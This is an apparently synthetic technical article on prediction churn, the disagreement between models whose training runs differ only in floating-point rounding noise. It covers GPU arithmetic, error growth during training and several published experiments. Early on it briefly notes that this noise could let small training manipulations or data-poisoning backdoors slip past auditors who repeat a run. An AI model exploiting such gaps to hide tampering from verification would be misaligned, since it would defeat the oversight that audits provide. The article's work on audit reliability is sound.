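# Prediction churn and functional divergence between training runs that differ only in numerical noise

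## What churn is and how rounding differences enter a training run

Prediction churn is the fraction of inputs on which two models predict different labels. It occurs even between models that should be identical. A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, ending in one trained model. It consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and the computer rounds the result of nearly every one. Two runs with the same data, code, settings and random seed can still round differently in the last digits. These tiny differences, called numerical noise, change the computed values but not the intended mathematics. The two runs usually reach nearly the same accuracy but produce different models.

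Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much models differ when only numerical noise separates their training runs. They trained a small image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. They fixed every deliberate source of randomness, so only the low-level arithmetic of cuDNN, a library of neural-network routines for graphics processors (GPUs), could vary. Accuracy stayed around 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, but any two of the models gave different labels on an average of 10.5% of the test images.

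Churn matters to users because they see individual answers, not an average. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber et al., 2021) gives the example of a model that detects a disease. Nobody wants a patient's result to change because the developer retrained the model on the same data. Churn is a harder problem for an auditor, who repeats all or part of a training run to check that the developer did what it declared. If an honest repeat disagrees with the original on a tenth of the images, a disagreement of that size is not evidence of cheating, and it could conceal a small amount of cheating. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026), which describes a language model that the company Gensyn built for exact checking, warns about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted through the training data. A backdoor may need only a few data points, and approximate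 checks of a training run can miss it.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates the resulting rounding with a toy format that keeps three significant digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, needs five digits and rounding drops the final 3.4.

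What disappears depends on the order of the additions. Warden, in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, gives an example in the ordinary 32-bit format. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers in this format lie about 0.00000012 apart, so anything smaller than half that gap vanishes when the computer adds it to 1. Take a = b = 0.00000005 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0.0000001 + 1 = 1.00000012

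a + (b + c) = 0.00000005 + 1 = 1

In the first line, the two small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough to affect the result after rounding. In the second, each is added to the 1 separately and lost to rounding. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the sum. Even a short list can produce many different sums. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

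Rounding makes a sum differ between runs only if the order of addition changes, which often happens on a GPU. The GPU splits a long sum across many cores, and each core adds up its own portion. One fast way to combine the portions is the atomic add, which lets each core add its portion to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every portion is counted, but not in what order. The order depends on timing, which varies with whether a core found its data in the nearby cache or whether another task interrupted it.

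Routines on parallel hardware can avoid this by combining the portions in a fixed tree, and many do. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. But training requires both a forward pass, in which the network computes its answer, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. *Reproducibility* (2018, last updated in May 2026), a documentation page for PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, lists three fast routines for attention, the central operation of language models. Their forward passes repeat exactly, but by default their backward passes do not. The page also warns about an optional feature that times several convolution algorithms at the start and keeps the fastest. Small variations in timing can cause two runs on the same machine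 to use different algorithms.

### From one step to the next

Once a difference enters the gradient, it enters the weights. In plain gradient descent each step computes

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t)

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose runs A and B hold identical weights up to step t, and then one sum in B's gradient rounds differently, by an amount ε. After the step their weights differ by ηε. At the next step both runs process the same examples, but they compute gradients at two slightly different points, so the gradients differ even if the computer rounds perfectly from then on. If δ is the gap between the two sets of weights, then to a first approximation

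δ(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH) δ(t)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, that is, its curvature. Along directions where the curvature lies between 0 and 2/η, the gap shrinks. Where the curvature is negative or larger than 2/η, the gap grows at every step, and each step adds fresh rounding on top.

This compounding is what makes training so much more sensitive than a single calculation. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, compared two mathematically identical ways of computing one matrix product. The results differed slightly, yet in 10,000 trials the largest output never changed place. (The matrices were random, so the test is about arithmetic and not about any trained model.)

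Summers and Dinneen tested how a tiny change affects a whole training run. They switched off all nondeterminism, trained a model, and then trained it again after changing one weight by the smallest step the 32-bit format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch (a single pass through the training data), 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the gap had nearly closed, with accuracies of 90.0% and 90.12%. The change to the weight was deliberate rather than natural noise, but it was no bigger than one rounding error.

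### Seeds, noise and machines

Three sources of variation are easy to run together, and a great deal of confusion in this literature comes from doing so.

Much of the randomness in training is deliberate. The program sets random initial weights, shuffles the training data and randomly crops or flips images. It does this with a random number generator initialized with a number called the seed, and the same seed in the same software environment produces the same random choices. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) follows an older convention in calling these factors "algorithmic", and calls those that come from hardware and software "implementation-level". Many studies of churn change the seed between runs, so their models start from different weights or see the data in a different order, and their results do not isolate numerical noise.

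Run-to-run noise is the variation that remains between runs on one machine with the seed fixed. It comes from atomic adds and from algorithms that the software picks by timing. No seed controls it, and developers can only switch it off, as Summers and Dinneen point out. Doing so slowed cuDNN by about 15% in their case, and Warden cites a training job that went from 28 to 105 minutes. The noise visibly affects even tiny models. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained a small network 1,000 times from identical inputs, with only one nondeterministic operation in the program. The runs reached similar losses but produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

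Two machines can also give different results even if each gives the same result every time. Donaghy and colleagues therefore separate determinism, the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which they use in the stricter sense of the same bits on different hardware. One of their examples is the expression a × b + c. Some chips compute it in a single instruction that rounds once, while others multiply and then add, rounding twice. The compiler's choice varies by platform. Another example is the treatment of numbers extremely close to zero, which Apple's GPUs replace with zero and NVIDIA's keep by default. Results can also differ without a change of hardware. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) varied the execution configuration, the low-level settings that alter rounding but not the objective. Five out of five runs with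 one configuration matched bit for bit, while different configurations produced different models.

Auditors will often be in this last situation because they rarely own the developer's cluster. The developer can truthfully report a deterministic run, and an auditor using the same code and seed can still get different weights. The seed can also cause differences. According to Donaghy and colleagues, a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU turn the same seed into three different sequences of random numbers. Two parties who believe they have fixed the seed may therefore be comparing runs that shuffle the data differently, which is a much larger change than rounding.

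NVIDIA now lets programmers choose how reproducible sums on its GPUs should be: no guarantee, identical results on repeated runs on the same GPU, or identical results across its GPUs. With the strictest setting, large sums take 20% to 30% longer.

### Noise after training is over

Rounding differences can also change the output of a finished model, even though its weights are fixed. Thinking Machines Lab sent one question 1,000 times to a large language model, Qwen3-235B, with random sampling turned off, and received 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then began to differ. This happened because the server processes requests in batches. The size of the batch determines how the GPU divides its sums, so other users' requests can change the rounding in one user's answer. With routines that add in the same order regardless of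 batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports the same dependence on the batch in text-to-image models.

None of that is divergence between training runs, because there was only one set of weights. Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured the effects of noise in training and in inference (running the finished model) separately on their small network. About 12% of the output values differed from the reference when only inference was noisy, 16% when only training was noisy, and 21% when both were. The differences were a few parts in a million, far too small to count as a change of behaviour, and they varied a good deal. Still, inference noise made up a sizeable share. Anyone who wants to attribute churn to training should first run each model twice on the test set and confirm that the results match.

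### A definition of churn, and a softer one

The term comes from Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), who were writing about a different situation. A company replaces a classifier with a new version, trained with more data or new features, and many predictions change for no benefit. Such changes disorient users and upset other software that depends on the predictions. They also make it expensive to establish that the new version is better. Bhojanapalli and colleagues applied the measure to models from the same architecture and the same training data. For two models with weights w₁ and w₂, let ŷ₁(x) and ŷ₂(x) be the labels to which they give the highest probability on input x. Then

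churn(w₁, w₂) = P[ŷ₁(x) ≠ ŷ₂(x)]

where the probability runs over inputs x from the data distribution. On a test set, it is the number of disagreements divided by the number of examples. The correct answers do not appear in the formula, so one can measure churn on unlabelled data.

Churn has an obvious weakness: it registers only the top label. If one model gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives 0.49 and 0.51, they disagree completely as far as churn goes, although they hardly differ. If the first gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the second 0.51 and 0.49, churn registers nothing. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore define surrogate churn, which compares the whole vectors of probabilities, p from one model and q from the other:

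SChurn(α) = ½ · E[ ‖(p / max p)^α − (q / max q)^α‖₁ ]

Here E is the average over inputs, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences across classes. Dividing by the largest entry sets the top class to 1 in each vector. With α = 1, surrogate churn is about 0.04 for the near-tie above and about 0.48 for the pair that agrees on the label but not on the confidence. As α increases, every entry below 1 shrinks towards 0, so only the top label counts in the limit and surrogate churn becomes ordinary churn. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found substantial surrogate churn when they varied the seed, so near-ties alone do not explain the disagreements.

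### How much churn a given accuracy allows

Accuracy does set a ceiling. If both models label an input correctly, they give the same label. Every disagreement therefore involves at least one error:

{ŷ₁ ≠ ŷ₂} ⊆ {ŷ₁ ≠ y} ∪ {ŷ₂ ≠ y}

where y is the true label. The probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities, so with error rates e₁ and e₂,

churn ≤ e₁ + e₂

which completes the proof. A little bookkeeping gives an exact version. Let b be the fraction of inputs that both models get wrong, and d the part of b on which they choose different wrong labels. The first model alone is wrong on e₁ − b of the inputs and the second alone on e₂ − b, so

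churn = (e₁ − b) + (e₂ − b) + d

The first two terms count the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong. The last term counts the cases where both are wrong but make different predictions.

Now take two models that are each 90% accurate on 10,000 images, so that each makes 1,000 errors. The possibilities include these:

| Images both get wrong | One right, one wrong | Both wrong, differently | Churn |
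|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 20% |

The two middle rows have the same churn, but switching models would affect users quite differently in each case. In one, switching never turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the other, it does so for 500 images and corrects the answers for 500 others, so accuracy does not change.

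The same arithmetic applies to the 10.5% churn in the opening example. If two such models made errors independently, they would both be wrong on only about 100 images, and churn would be at least 18%. For churn to be as low as 10.5%, they must both be wrong on at least 475. Runs that differ only in numerical noise therefore fail on far more of the same images than they would by chance.

When two models disagree on an image, either one is right or both are wrong, and how often each happens depends on the task. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared runs with different seeds and reported churn separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images, so these shares can be calculated from their figures. On CIFAR-10, churn was 5.7%, and both models were wrong in roughly one in seven disagreements. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and therefore many more possible wrong answers, churn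 was 15.2%, and both models were wrong in about two in five disagreements.

Accuracy alone does not determine churn. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier repeatedly with the same initial weights and data order. On a CPU, the runs averaged 91.76% accuracy and had no churn. On a GPU, where the runs differed only in numerical noise, they averaged 91.75% accuracy and had 3.7% churn.

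## Experiments that leave only numerical noise switched on

Numerical noise alone caused 10.5% churn in Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiment, but only 3.7% in one by Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Each figure needs to be compared with the churn between ordinary runs, which also differ in initial weights and data order. Noise alone would produce nearly as much churn as ordinary runs if those disagreed on 10.7% of the images in the first experiment, but less than half as much if they disagreed on 8% in the second. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups compared noise with these other sources of churn, and their results conflict.

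### Early comparisons

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs per run. Fifty runs used the same seeds, so they differed only in GPU noise, and another fifty each had their own seeds. The standard deviation of test accuracy across the same-seed runs was 74% of that across the different-seed runs, and for test loss the ratio was 87%. They concluded that GPU noise dominates the randomness of training.

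Their data support a weaker claim. The variances of independent sources add up, so the ratio of standard deviations, 0.74, has to be squared to give noise's share of the variance in accuracy, which is 55% at best. With only fifty runs per group, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 96% if the scores follow a normal distribution. The standard deviations of accuracy, 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points, are also roughly ten times those found in other CIFAR-10 studies, while the loss hardly varies, so the accuracy and loss columns may be swapped. Morin and Willetts did not report churn.

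Bhojanapalli and colleagues did, and by training on a CPU as well as a GPU they gained a control with no noise at all. They trained a ResNet-32 five times under each condition. To fix the data order and the random crops and flips, they generated the batches in advance and stored them, so each run saw the same images in the same form at the same step. With nothing fixed, churn on the CPU was 7.96%. Fixing one or both of the deliberate sources gave these results:

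| Identical across runs | Churn on CPU | Churn on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Data order and augmentation | 7.87% | 7.73% |
| Initial weights | 5.74% | 5.85% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% |

The bottom row shows the effect of numerical noise alone. On the GPU, the weights of identically configured runs diverged within 100 steps, or about two epochs at the batch size of 1,024 images. On the CPU, the weights were still identical after 10,000 steps, so an uncontrolled seed did not cause the divergence.

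In the other two rows, churn is about the same on both machines, so GPU noise adds nothing measurable once the runs already differ in some other way. The initial weights also matter a good deal in this experiment, since runs that share them disagree less even if they see the data in different orders.

### One source at a time

To compare every source of randomness on equal terms, Summers and Dinneen gave each source its own seed. They tested one source at a time by training 100 models with different values of its seed and holding the other seeds constant. The cuDNN noise has no seed, so they instead switched it on for its own group of runs and kept it off while testing the other sources. The effect of this noise is small at first. In one of their tests, it changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

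The experiments used a 14-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. The one-bit test was also extended to 100 runs, each changing a different, randomly chosen weight by one bit and keeping everything else fixed.

| What varied between runs | Churn | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Accuracy gained by averaging two models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% | 0.23 | 1.82 |
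| Data order | 10.6% | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 10.7% | 0.23 | 1.83 |
| cuDNN noise | 10.5% | 0.22 | 1.76 |
| One bit of one weight | 10.6% | 0.21 | 1.82 |
| All sources (except the bit change) | 10.7% | 0.26 | 1.82 |

The last column shows the gain from averaging two models' predictions, which indicates whether the models differ in substance. Averaging two identical models would gain nothing, so a gain means that they make different mistakes. By this measure, too, rounding differences separate two models about as much as starting them from entirely different weights. Averaging several models also reduces churn, but it requires training them all.

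In this experiment, the effects of the four ordinary sources clearly do not add together. Together they give a standard deviation of 0.26 points, hardly more than any one of them produces alone, and removing any one leaves the variation almost unchanged. If they contributed independently, the standard deviation would be about 0.47 points, the square root of the sum of their variances. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the variation comes from noise and what share from the seed, as Morin and Willetts did.

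Exponential growth with a ceiling would produce this pattern. Suppose the gap between two runs keeps doubling until the models differ about as much as two models from this training procedure ever do. A gap that starts ten million times smaller then needs only about 23 more doublings to reach the same size. Summers and Dinneen's training took nearly 49,000 steps, so this delay could easily have no visible effect on the final gap.

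The early epochs are consistent with this. In the one-bit pair described earlier, one model had reached 41.27% accuracy after three epochs and the other 30.85%. That gap later closed, but across the 100 one-bit runs, the average pair of finished models still gave different labels on 10.6% of the test images.

### Other networks and other data

Summers and Dinneen did not repeat the cuDNN noise test on other models. They used the one-bit change as a stand-in, which is reasonable because the two had the same effect on the 14-layer network, but the results below come from a deliberate disturbance rather than natural noise.

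| Model and data | Churn from one bit | Churn from all sources |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| Two-layer network (fully connected), CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| Two-layer network (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
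| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |

The ImageNet row is based on 20 runs per condition and the other rows on 100. In the language-model row, churn is the fraction of positions in a text at which two models predict a different next word. The one-bit figure in that row is slightly higher than the figure for all sources. Summers and Dinneen explain that such reversals can happen because each test fixes the remaining seeds at one arbitrary value, which may give slightly more or less variation than average.

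A one-bit change is enough to produce nearly all the churn in most of these models, but not in the linear model. That model has no hidden layers, and its loss is convex, so the loss surface is a single bowl. The curvature is never negative, and a small enough learning rate η keeps it below 2/η, so nothing makes the gap between two runs grow. The runs with a one-bit change therefore stayed close throughout training and ended with identical predictions on every test image.

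That null result also helps to validate the method. Linear models showed 5.5% churn when all the sources varied, so they would very probably have disagreed somewhere if the data order had accidentally differed between the one-bit runs. They never disagreed, which makes an uncontrolled seed an unlikely cause of the large effect in deeper networks.

Instability appears with the first hidden layer, though not always at full strength. In the convolutional two-layer network, a one-bit change produced only half of the total churn. The same was true on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which the model was over 99% accurate. Summers and Dinneen suggest, without testing this directly, that the strength of the instability depends on some combination of the architecture, its capacity and how much it overfits the training data.

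### Noise that begins late

The first few epochs are not uniquely sensitive to randomness, so keeping only those epochs deterministic does not remove most of the variation between runs. Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for a number of epochs and then let one source of randomness vary until the end, using 100 models for each source and starting point. Even when the randomness began after epoch 50 of 500, the final models varied nearly as much in accuracy as when it was present from the start. The variation fell gradually as the starting point moved later.

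They measured the spread of accuracy here, not churn, so it is unclear whether individual predictions follow the same curve. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, partly addresses this question by changing a single weight at different points in training and comparing the finished model with an undisturbed run from the same seed. The earlier the change, the more predictions differed. An auditor who repeats only the last part of a run from a saved copy of the weights should therefore expect less churn than one who repeats the whole run.

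Summers and Dinneen also tried to make training less sensitive by using different amounts of momentum (a running average of past gradients that smooths the steps), the Adam optimizer, and a cap on the size of gradients. None of these reduced the variation. In a test that varied the data order, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.40 to 0.10 raised churn slightly, from 10.6% to 11.6%.

### How rounding errors grow without ruining the training

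These experiments establish that tiny differences grow, but they do not explain why the growth stops before training breaks down. Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, approached the problem with the tools that numerical analysts use to simulate heat and fluids. They began with a simple way of adding rounding errors on purpose. Instead of subtracting η g(t) from the weights at each step, they computed

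w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/k) × (k g(t))

where k is an odd whole number and g is the gradient, or its running average if training uses momentum. On paper the two k's cancel. In floating point, the division and the multiplications each round, so the result can differ from η g(t) in its last bit. A power of two would have no effect, because dividing a binary number by two changes only its exponent. Each odd k above 1 produces its own pattern of last-bit errors, and this lets an experimenter repeat a run with different numerical noise on a machine that is otherwise deterministic.

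Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with six values of k (including 1, the ordinary step) and six data orders, always from the same initial weights. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 0.16 percentage points when they varied k with the data order fixed, and 0.17 points when they varied the data order. With one of the data orders, final accuracy ranged from 92.99% to 93.87%, although the six runs differed only in last-bit errors. These figures measure only accuracy, so we can't infer from them how much churn the noise caused.

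Rounding errors still produced a standard deviation of 0.15 points when the researchers replaced the network's activation function, ReLU, with a smooth function called Swish. They had first suspected ReLU because its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so a rounding error that flips the sign of a tiny input can switch part of a gradient on or off. The effect of rounding also persisted with another architecture, another dataset, the Adam optimizer and 64-bit arithmetic.

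Sun and colleagues found that the gap between the weights of disturbed and undisturbed runs grew above a certain learning rate and shrank below it. They tested several fixed rates, taking more steps at the smaller ones so that the product of rate and steps stayed the same. The result is good evidence that the growth comes from the size of the steps. But the experiment covers only the initial part of training, so it does not establish that anyone could train a network to full accuracy at a rate that keeps rounding errors small.

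Their theory treats each training step as a multiplication of whatever error is already there. They analysed a very small network with one convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights (the kernel) across an image, and a training set of a single image. For a pattern of spatial frequency ω in the kernel, each step multiplies the error by

A(ω) = 1 − η (α + ½ a β |Î(ω)|²)

Here α is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. The number a is the predicted probability minus the true label, β controls how sharply the Swish function bends, and Î(ω) is the strength of frequency ω in the image. Errors shrink if A lies between −1 and 1 and grow otherwise.

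The error can grow in two ways. If the bracket is positive and η is too large, A falls below −1, and the error flips sign and grows at every step. If the true label is 1, a is negative, and without enough weight decay the bracket becomes negative and A rises above 1. In the general formula for the gap, these cases correspond to curvature above 2/η and negative curvature. Lowering the learning rate can stop the growth in the first case but only reduces the growth per step in the second.

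In a linear system, such as a simulation of heat flow, an error factor outside this range makes the solution blow up. According to Sun and colleagues, neural networks avoid this because they are nonlinear. The formula holds while the kernel's responses are close to zero, where the activation function bends. Growth pushes the responses away from zero, into regions where the function is nearly straight and the conditions for stability can be easier to meet. The growth then stops until the data push the responses back toward zero, and it starts again. Sun and colleagues call these bursts restrained instabilities. Small errors accumulate during each burst, but training still works overall.

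They connect this with the "edge of stability", which other researchers had already observed in neural networks. During gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers slightly above. If so, training naturally reaches the point where small gaps begin to widen, and the sensitivity is plausibly a normal feature of training rather than the result of a badly chosen setting. However, the theory does not predict how much churn will result, and its one-image network is much simpler than a ResNet-56.

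### Half of the churn or nearly all of it?

The two churn studies disagree about more than the effect of noise. Summers and Dinneen find churn of between 10.5% and 10.7% from every source of variation alone. Bhojanapalli and colleagues find 3.7% from noise alone, about 5.8% when the data order also differs, and nearly 8% when the initial weights differ. Models in the first set-up therefore end up about equally far apart whatever separated them at first, while those in the second still show some effect of a common starting point at the end of training.

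An independent replication would help decide which result is typical. A 2022 reproduction attempt, *[Re] Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, covered only image classification because of the training time required, and its abstract describes tests of Summers and Dinneen's claims but gives no result. Jordan replicated the central finding. He built a training program for CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation. With all three fixed, it produces the same network every time. He then multiplied a single weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the disturbed and undisturbed models disagreed on an average of 5.14% of the test images, while models with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

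Multiplying a weight by 1.001 changes it by roughly ten thousand times the smallest possible amount, so this was not strictly numerical noise. But Jordan reports a similar effect from computing just the first training step in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, which changes only the rounding.

Jordan also found that the result depends on the length of training, which at first seems to reconcile the two studies. Small differences apparently need longer training to have as much effect as large ones. In short runs, changing one weight led to 7.0% to 7.5% churn, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds. He found a similar pattern in his experiments with seeds, where he trained 4,000 models in each condition and compared runs that varied one deliberate source of randomness with runs that varied all three. After a single epoch, varying one source gave 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy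 than varying all three. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation was nearly the same, at 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when all three sources did.

However, training length cannot explain the 3.7%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues report training on CIFAR for 450 epochs, almost as long as Summers and Dinneen's 500 and far longer than Jordan's 128. When Summers and Dinneen shortened their training to 200 epochs, changing one bit still produced 10.3% churn, compared with 10.6% from all sources together. Even in Jordan's short runs, the small change produced more than 80% of the full churn, compared with about 46% for Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

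Late-arriving noise does not explain the result either, because the weights separated within about two epochs. Chance is also an unlikely cause. There were only five runs per condition, but the churn of 3.7% varied by just 0.14 points. Churn was zero on the CPU, which shows that the controls were sound.

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained several networks with only numerical noise, with only deliberate randomness, and with both. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, noise alone gave 14.68% churn and deliberate randomness alone gave 14.89%. Summers and Dinneen found nearly equal effects too, on a smaller network. For most of the other networks, however, noise gave less churn than the deliberate sources, as it did for Bhojanapalli and colleagues. The relative effect of noise therefore changed with the network and the data, even within one laboratory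 and one protocol.

Zhuang and colleagues found that the amount of churn caused by noise also depends on the GPU. Among those they compared, it was highest on the V100, which they attribute to its larger number of cores and therefore more parallel addition. This implies that disturbances do not always grow to the same ceiling. Summers and Dinneen used V100s, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues do not name their GPU, so the choice of GPU might explain some of the discrepancy. It cannot explain all of it, because the increase from 5.7% to 8% when the initial weights differ also appears on the CPU.

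In one experiment, they ruled out noise from the GPU by training small networks on a TPU, a Google chip that repeats its calculations exactly. They changed only the random seed that sets the order of the training images. Changing the order normally changes which images share a batch, and so the mathematics of each step. They therefore also tried a single batch containing all 50,000 images. The gradient is then a sum over the same images in every run, and only the order of addition can differ. The finished models still disagreed, which shows that numerical noise alone was enough to cause churn.

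Optimizer settings remain a possible explanation. The peak learning rates were similar relative to batch size, but Summers and Dinneen lowered the rate smoothly, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues lowered it in sudden steps. Summers and Dinneen also used five times as much weight decay. Because weight decay continually shrinks the weights, more of it should erase the influence of the initial values sooner, which would remove the staircase. In a separate test with different seeds, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 8.4% churn without weight decay and 5.72% with it. They did not repeat that test with noise alone, so the weight decay explanation remains a guess.

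Jordan points out that earlier studies disagree about seeds in a similar way. Fort and colleagues (2019) found that the initial weights affect churn more than the data order does when the learning rate is below its best value, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found the data order more important. Which source matters more therefore seems to depend on the training set-up. Zhuang and colleagues changed a single setting with only numerical noise switched on. They trained the same small network with and without batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, and concluded that such design choices can amplify or curb the effect of noise. But the set-ups of Summers and Dinneen and of Bhojanapalli and colleagues differ in several settings at once, so we cannot tell from their figures alone which setting is responsible. For now, an auditor can reliably find out how much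 churn to expect from an honest repeat only by training the same model several times on the same type of hardware and measuring it.

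## Why accuracy barely moves while individual answers change

Summers and Dinneen's noise-only models disagree on about 1,050 of the 10,000 test images, but the standard deviation of their accuracy is only 22 images. Most of the changes must therefore cancel out, with the second model correcting about as many answers as it spoils. This balance arises without anything in the training procedure enforcing it, because each image goes right or wrong almost independently of the others, just as a thousand independent coin tosses give close to 500 heads.

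The main evidence for this comes from Jordan, who trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, 60,000 times for each length. He gave every run its own seed, so his models differ in initial weights, data order and augmentation, not just in numerical noise. The 64-epoch models averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst models were 1.4 points apart.

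### Lucky seeds do not stay lucky

A gap of 1.4 points looks like a real difference in quality, because less than one point separated the two best methods for most of CIFAR-10's history. So a developer might well be tempted to train with many seeds and keep the best model.

Jordan tested whether some seeds really produce better models by splitting the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scoring every model on both. If so, a model that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. This was true for short training runs, but after 64 epochs the correlation between the two scores had nearly disappeared. The best model on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of models on the first half beat the average on the second by just 0.02 points.

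### Errors on different images are nearly independent

The same is true of single images. Two errors are independent if knowing that a model got one image wrong gives no information about whether it got the other wrong. Jordan's example is test images 776 and 796. Of the 60,000 models, 21,736 (36.2%) classified the first correctly and 36,392 (60.7%) the second. If the errors are independent, about 22.0% of the models, or 13,180, should get both right. The actual number was 13,103, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

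Of the nearly 50 million pairs of images in the test set, only five deviated from independence by 2 percentage points or more. Tiny deviations could still add up over so many pairs, so Jordan also checked their combined effect. He simulated each image as a biased coin that comes up "wrong" as often as the real models got that image wrong. With 10,000 such coins, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, very close to the 0.149 of the real models.

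If every image had the same 5.6% chance of an error, the standard deviation of accuracy would be about 0.23 points. The true variance is roughly 2.5 times smaller because the chance of an error differs between images. Many images get the same result in nearly every run, so they contribute almost nothing to the variance.

Errors on different test examples become independent only as training converges. After 4 epochs, independent errors would give accuracy a standard deviation of 0.22 points between runs, but the actual standard deviation was 0.56. Some of those partly trained models were better overall than others.

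### Accuracy on one test set and accuracy in general

Interpreting Jordan's results requires distinguishing two kinds of variance. Test-set variance is how much accuracy on one fixed test set varies across runs. Distribution-wise variance is how much true accuracy varies across runs, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of images from the same source. Errors that occur independently on different images add to test-set variance but average out over an unlimited supply, so distribution-wise variance comes only from errors that tend to occur together.

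Nobody has unlimited images, but Jordan proves that one can estimate the distribution-wise variance by subtracting the coin tosses from the test-set variance:

distribution-wise variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [test-set variance − (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Here n is the number of test images and pᵢ is the fraction of runs that get image i wrong. For the 64-epoch models, this gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 on the test set, which is a factor of 20 in variance. For the 4-epoch models the estimate is 0.52 points, so nearly all of their variation reflects real differences in accuracy between runs. Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet and found standard deviations of 0.118 points on the test set and 0.034 on the distribution.

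A larger test set would therefore remove most of the variation. On a million images, the coin tosses would contribute about 0.015 points instead of 0.145. On a small test, they contribute far more. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives scores for repeated, unchanged configurations on ARC-AGI-2, a small benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. One configuration scored between 27.78% and 34.44% in five attempts, and the pooled standard deviation over nine configurations was 1.94 points. These configurations reuse saved models, so the spread illustrates how noisy a small test can be but provides little information about training.

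Jordan's follow-up paper, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), confirmed the main finding with a much faster training method. He ran six settings 10,000 times each. The distribution-wise standard deviations were between 0.018 and 0.037 points, four to seven times smaller than those on the test set. None of these runs lasted longer than about 20 epochs, so the variation seems to depend on how far a model has converged, not on how many epochs it took.

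### Does the result carry over to numerical noise?

Jordan's 60,000 runs varied the seed, so applying their statistics to numerical noise requires evidence that noise has a similar effect. The best evidence is his finding that, in long training runs, slightly changing one weight or the rounding of the first step makes two models differ about as much as changing the seed does. It is therefore reasonable to treat models that differ only in numerical noise as draws from the same population as models trained with different seeds.

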